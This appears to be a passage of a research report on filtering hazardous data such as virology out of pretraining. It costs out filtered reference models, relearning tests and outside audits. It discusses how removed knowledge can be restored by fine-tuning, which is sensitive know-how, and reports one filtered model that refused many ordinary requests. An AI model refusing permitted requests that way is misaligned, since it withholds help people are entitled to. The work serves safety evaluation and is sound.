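Rathi and Radford's slowdown of more than 7,000-fold is a poor basis for extrapolation. Their runs span nearly three orders of magnitude, but the largest is almost seven orders of magnitude below a likely frontier run of late 2026. The figure is itself an extrapolation, and holding out the largest model would test the trend over only half an order of magnitude.

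Roland and colleagues' claim that the gap widens with size is better supported. Their evidence covers four orders of magnitude and three removed subjects. The two largest sizes have only one run each, so I would want repeat runs at those sizes before estimating the slope. At the Deep Ignorance training speed and the November 2026 price, running two more seeds of the filtered model and its unfiltered twin at 5 billion parameters would cost about $25,000.

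## Building a reference alongside a production model

The company training a frontier model can get much closer to a full-size reference than anyone else. It has the corpus, usually with spare text to replace whatever a filter removes. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic kept their paired datasets the same size by drawing replacements from a larger pool of documents. The company also has its training recipe and the small test runs that led to it. Any test run that used the final recipe can serve as an unfiltered twin the company has already paid for.

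The costs below assume a production run the size of Grok 4's, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, which would cost about $1.0 billion. With 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 2 trillion parameters and train on 41 trillion tokens. The costs also assume that 1% of those tokens, or 410 billion, belong to the forget domain.

| Design | Added compute, as a share of production | Added cost | Orders of magnitude left to extrapolate |
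|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered copies of five test runs | 0.11% | $1.1 million | 3 |
| One reference at 1% of production compute | 1%, or 2% with a twin | $10–20 million | 2 |
| One reference at 10% of production compute | 10%, or 20% with a twin | $100–200 million | 1 |
| Filtered base, with the removed data restored in a final stage | About 10% | $100 million | 0 |
| Complete second production run | 100% | $1.0 billion | 0 |

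Filtering adds little to these costs. If it took as many GPU-hours per token as in Deep Ignorance, filtering all 41 trillion tokens would cost about $630,000. The copies of the test runs need only 1.3 trillion filtered tokens, which would cost $20,000 to filter.

### Copying the test runs

The five test runs in the table range from 0.6 billion to 65 billion parameters, and each uses ten times the compute of the one before. The largest accounts for about $1.0 million of the $1.1 million total. It would use 22 times as much compute as a Deep Ignorance model.

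These copies would show a trend over four orders of magnitude, leaving three to extrapolate. If the losses at both ends of the range have errors of 1%, the predicted slowdown at production size would typically be off by a factor of 1.2, or by a factor of 2 if the errors are 4%. Both figures assume the trend stays straight.

A developer will have run many other experiments with settings it later rejected. If these experiments used 10% of the production compute in total, copying all of them would cost $100 million and add little, because only copies of runs with the final recipe help to predict the production model.

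### Training one larger reference

At 1% of production compute, a reference would have about 200 billion parameters, large enough for chat training and for tests in which the model reasons at length or uses tools. The developer may also need to train a twin, which doubles the cost. A smaller model from the same product line could serve as the twin if the developer pretrained it from scratch on the same corpus. Developers train many small models partly on a larger model's outputs, and those would not be a fair match.

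A single larger pair isn't enough to establish a trend, but it can test the one found in the small pairs. Suppose extrapolating from the five small pairs gives a relearning budget of 40 million tokens for the larger reference. If the true figure is 35 million, the developer has some reason to extrapolate by another two orders of magnitude. If it is 5 million, the trend fails before reaching production size, and nobody should rely on the prediction.

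The small copies and a pair at 1% would together cost about $21 million, or 2% of the production run. This seems the best value for most developers. A pair at 10% costs ten times as much as one at 1% and shortens the extrapolation by one order of magnitude.

### Starting from a filtered base

A developer could also pretrain its production model on the filtered corpus and restore the removed text near the end. In the version costed here, the developer trains one base model on the first 90% of the tokens and then continues training it in two separate branches. The production branch trains for the last 10% on a mix that includes the 410 billion removed tokens. The reference branch trains on the same number of tokens, with ordinary text in place of the removed text.

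Apart from a complete second run, this is the only design in the table that produces a full-size reference. If the developer then applies unlearning to the production model, it can compare relearning budgets directly. But the developer has to trust its filter before the main run begins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long run and have to start again.

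The design also depends on the production model learning the restored subject well. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could retrain removed content into a model "reasonably efficiently", but the experiment they cite only delayed the start of filtering. It showed that models learn a lot from medical text in the first part of training, but didn't test how well they learn the subject when that text appears only at the end.

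Maiwald and colleagues restored removed data in protein models. At 3 billion parameters, recovering the twin's performance took at most about 0.4% of the pretraining compute. They then trained the twin, the filtered model and the restored model to predict laboratory measurements of mutations. On held-out viral proteins, the restored model's correlation with the measurements was within 0.001 of the twin's, while the filtered model's was 0.063 lower. By this test, knowledge added late helped further learning as much as knowledge acquired throughout pretraining.

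Restoring the viral proteins made the model somewhat worse on other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, while the training closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral ones. Maiwald and colleagues had trained on the viral proteins alone. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that, in language models, mixing specialised text with general text late in pretraining consistently worked better than continuing on specialised text alone. This favours spreading the removed text through a longer final stage.

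Restoring the filtered text late may still leave the production model slightly weaker. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, compared 1-billion-parameter models pretrained with and without a small share of specialised text, all later fine-tuned on that text. Early exposure lowered the final loss by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 2.0% for written music. For chemistry, the models without early exposure needed 1.4 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss.

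The penalty might be smaller in a production run. Each specialised dataset had only 300 million tokens, and the DatologyAI team attributes most of the benefit to less overfitting, which is worse when a model trains on a small dataset many times. A developer restoring 410 billion tokens could train the model on each document just once.

### Removing knowledge that arrived late

Knowledge that a model learns late in training may be easier to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two models that process images and text, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning method and settings, performance on the invented items collapsed within one pass through the data, but declined much more slowly on the real ones.

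The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because real landmarks are also connected to many other things a model has learned. Restored virology knowledge would have such connections too, so it should be harder to remove than an invented face.

Two other results point the same way as the face and landmark experiment:

- Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on six sets of facts, one after another. From the model's activations, a simple classifier could tell facts in the first set from facts in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, it still managed about 63%, against 50% for guessing. If late knowledge has a detectable signature, an unlearning method might find it easier to target.
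- The experiments in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that unlearning works better when the training text describes the knowledge to forget separately from the knowledge to keep. A filter creates roughly that separation. The paper leaves open whether the result holds for pretraining.

This matters little when a developer makes a claim about its own restored model, because the reference branch is the right comparison for that model however it acquired the knowledge, but it does matter for claims about an unlearning method. A method that fails on restored knowledge will probably also fail on knowledge learned throughout pretraining, but success on restored knowledge may not generalize.

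A developer can check this cheaply at 7 billion parameters. It would train an ordinary twin, a filtered reference and a restored branch. It would then apply the same unlearning method to the twin and the restored branch, and compare how fast each relearns. At 20 tokens per parameter, one set of runs would cost about $25,000, and three sets with different seeds would cost about $76,000.

### Filtered models as products

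Most proposals for filtered frontier models are about deployment. In his reply to Jerry Wei's account of filtering at Anthropic, Kyle O'Brien suggested pretraining on filtered data and splitting into two models after annealing. The general-use model would go straight to post-training and serve more than 99% of users. The restricted model would first train on the removed data and other sensitive material, and only registered users such as biologists could use it. O'Brien argues that relatively few scientists need the dangerous knowledge, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public.

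Rathi and Radford make a similar suggestion for models whose weights stay private. Anthropic describes the same goal, with a virology-capable model for a vetted biosecurity laboratory, but says training separate frontier models would be prohibitively expensive. It presents GRAM's removable modules as a cheaper alternative, but hasn't used them in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Its cost objection applies to separate full training runs, whereas O'Brien's branches would share most of their training.

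In O'Brien's plan, the restricted model gets extra training that the general-use model doesn't. That is fine for a product, but for measurement the general-use model would need the same amount of extra training, on ordinary text.

A product also has to respond sensibly to questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical words removed refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained without the flagged documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Refusing that many ordinary requests would ruin a chatbot, but the base model could still serve as a reference, because researchers can measure its loss and relearning budget before refusal training.

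Proposals to use filtered models for measurement are harder to find. Casper and colleagues make two suggestions that come close. The first is to compare models with and without knowledge of a subject on complex real-world tasks, giving both search tools. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. The second is to study models that never learned a subject to design better unlearning methods. Neither suggestion involves developers building a reference for their own production models, although the first would be much more informative with a model of near-frontier size.

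### What developers have disclosed

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use basic data filtering as a safety measure, citing documents including OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini and Google's technical report on Gemma 3. Stella Biderman told Fortune that OpenAI has hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o and its open-weights model.

Such statements don't show how well the filtering worked. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often leave out how much data a developer removed and how much compute the filtering used. They cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective for the open-weights model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found large effects in their own. The difference is hard to explain without details of the filters.

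The work by Chen and colleagues is the closest of these disclosures to a developer's published pair of models, but it doesn't give the models' exact size, report relearning results, or mention releasing the weights. Roland and colleagues, working with Anthropic, reported exact sizes and relearning results, but only for models of up to 5 billion parameters. Neither project compared a production model with its own filtered reference.

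### Delay, secrecy and conflicts of interest

Delay is less of a problem for the small designs than for a full second run. On 100,000 H100s, the copied test runs would take the equivalent of about four hours and a pair at 1% about three days. Both can run while the production model is in post-training. A pair at 10% would take four weeks. The filtered base would add about two weeks, and the filter would have to be ready before the main run could start.

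Developers also worry about competition and copyright if they reveal their data. A report can avoid some of these problems by giving the reference's size as a percentage of production compute and the removed text as a percentage of tokens, without naming the sources. The losses would still reveal a little about the quality of the corpus, so a developer might prefer to publish only the difference between the two models' losses.

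The removed documents need more protection because anyone who wants to undo the filter could use them as a ready-made fine-tuning set. Having them could matter more than having the computing time. Maiwald and colleagues' low recovery costs exclude the work of finding and preparing the right sequences, which was easy for them because most are public. When they removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter models got worse mostly on those families. The models didn't readily compensate by learning from related viruses, so controlling access to the missing data could be a useful safeguard.

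A list of blocked terms would have some of the same value to an attacker. But a developer can publish the filter's error rates without the list, and store the removed documents as securely as the model weights. Copying the test runs creates only weaker versions of dangerous models the developer already has. The filtered base is riskier in one respect, because its removed data has to be kept as a single collection ready for training. A thief who stole that collection along with the filtered weights would have everything needed to restore the knowledge.

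The hardest objection to answer is that the developer would be evaluating its own work. It chooses the tests, the fine-tuning settings and the filter, and if the filter missed some of the data it was meant to remove, the developer's unlearning would look better than it is. The developer can also decide not to publish a bad result. It could reduce the problem by setting the tests and the passing score before training the reference, but someone outside the company would still need to check that it had followed the plan.

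### Testing the pair from outside

An evaluator can measure relearning without receiving the weights. The developer could offer a private fine-tuning service for the reference, the twin and the unlearned model. The evaluator would submit training text, learning rates and a test set, and get back the loss and exam scores at regular intervals. The evaluator wouldn't need any generated text, which would limit what could leak.

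Commercial fine-tuning services already let outsiders modify models whose weights they can't see. Developers have to monitor these services for harmful training data, so an evaluator working on virology would need a separate service without that restriction. Access could require an application, as it does for the WMDP-Bio forget papers.

More technical arrangements look less practical for now. Casper and colleagues discuss running part of a model on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's, but work on small models suggests that outsiders can easily reconstruct the developer's part if it is small. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, is practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters.

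The evaluator also needs evidence that the developer has described the reference accurately. It could write a set of harmless invented facts in the style of virology papers and ask the developer to add a few hundred copies of each to the raw corpus before filtering. The twin should then be able to answer questions about these facts, but the reference shouldn't. If both can, the filter let the planted text through. If neither can, either the twin needed more copies to learn the facts or the developer never added them. A dishonest developer could remove the planted text by hand, so this test is better at detecting carelessness than fraud. An evaluator with access to the training logs could check more.

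The developer could release the weights of the smallest pairs. A pair with 2 billion parameters would probably add little risk, because the Deep Ignorance models are larger and already public.

### What a report on the pair should contain

Results from before post-training aren't enough, because ordinary training on permitted data can restore part of what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered twin's score before fine-tuning. The twin also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

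A useful report would cover at least the following:

| Subject | What the developer should publish |
|---|---|
| Forget domain | A definition that an outsider could use to label a document, including what the developer chose to keep |
| Filter | The share of tokens removed, with miss and false-alarm rates on real documents from the corpus |
| Training | Each model's compute as a share of production, the number of seeds, and every known difference between the reference and its twin |
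| Knowledge | Losses and exam scores on the forget domain, its closest neighbours and unrelated subjects, before and after post-training |
| Relearning | Full fine-tuning curves for the reference, the twin and the unlearned model, with the text, target and all learning rates tried |
| Tools | Results on the same tasks with and without search |
| Extrapolation | The prediction for the production model, its error range, and how well smaller pairs predicted the largest one |
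| Outside checks | Who tested the models, what access they had, and what the developer refused to let them test or publish |
| Abandoned work | Filters, sizes and unlearning methods that the developer tried but left out of the main results |

The relearning curves are probably the most valuable item, because a developer can lower an exam score without removing much knowledge.
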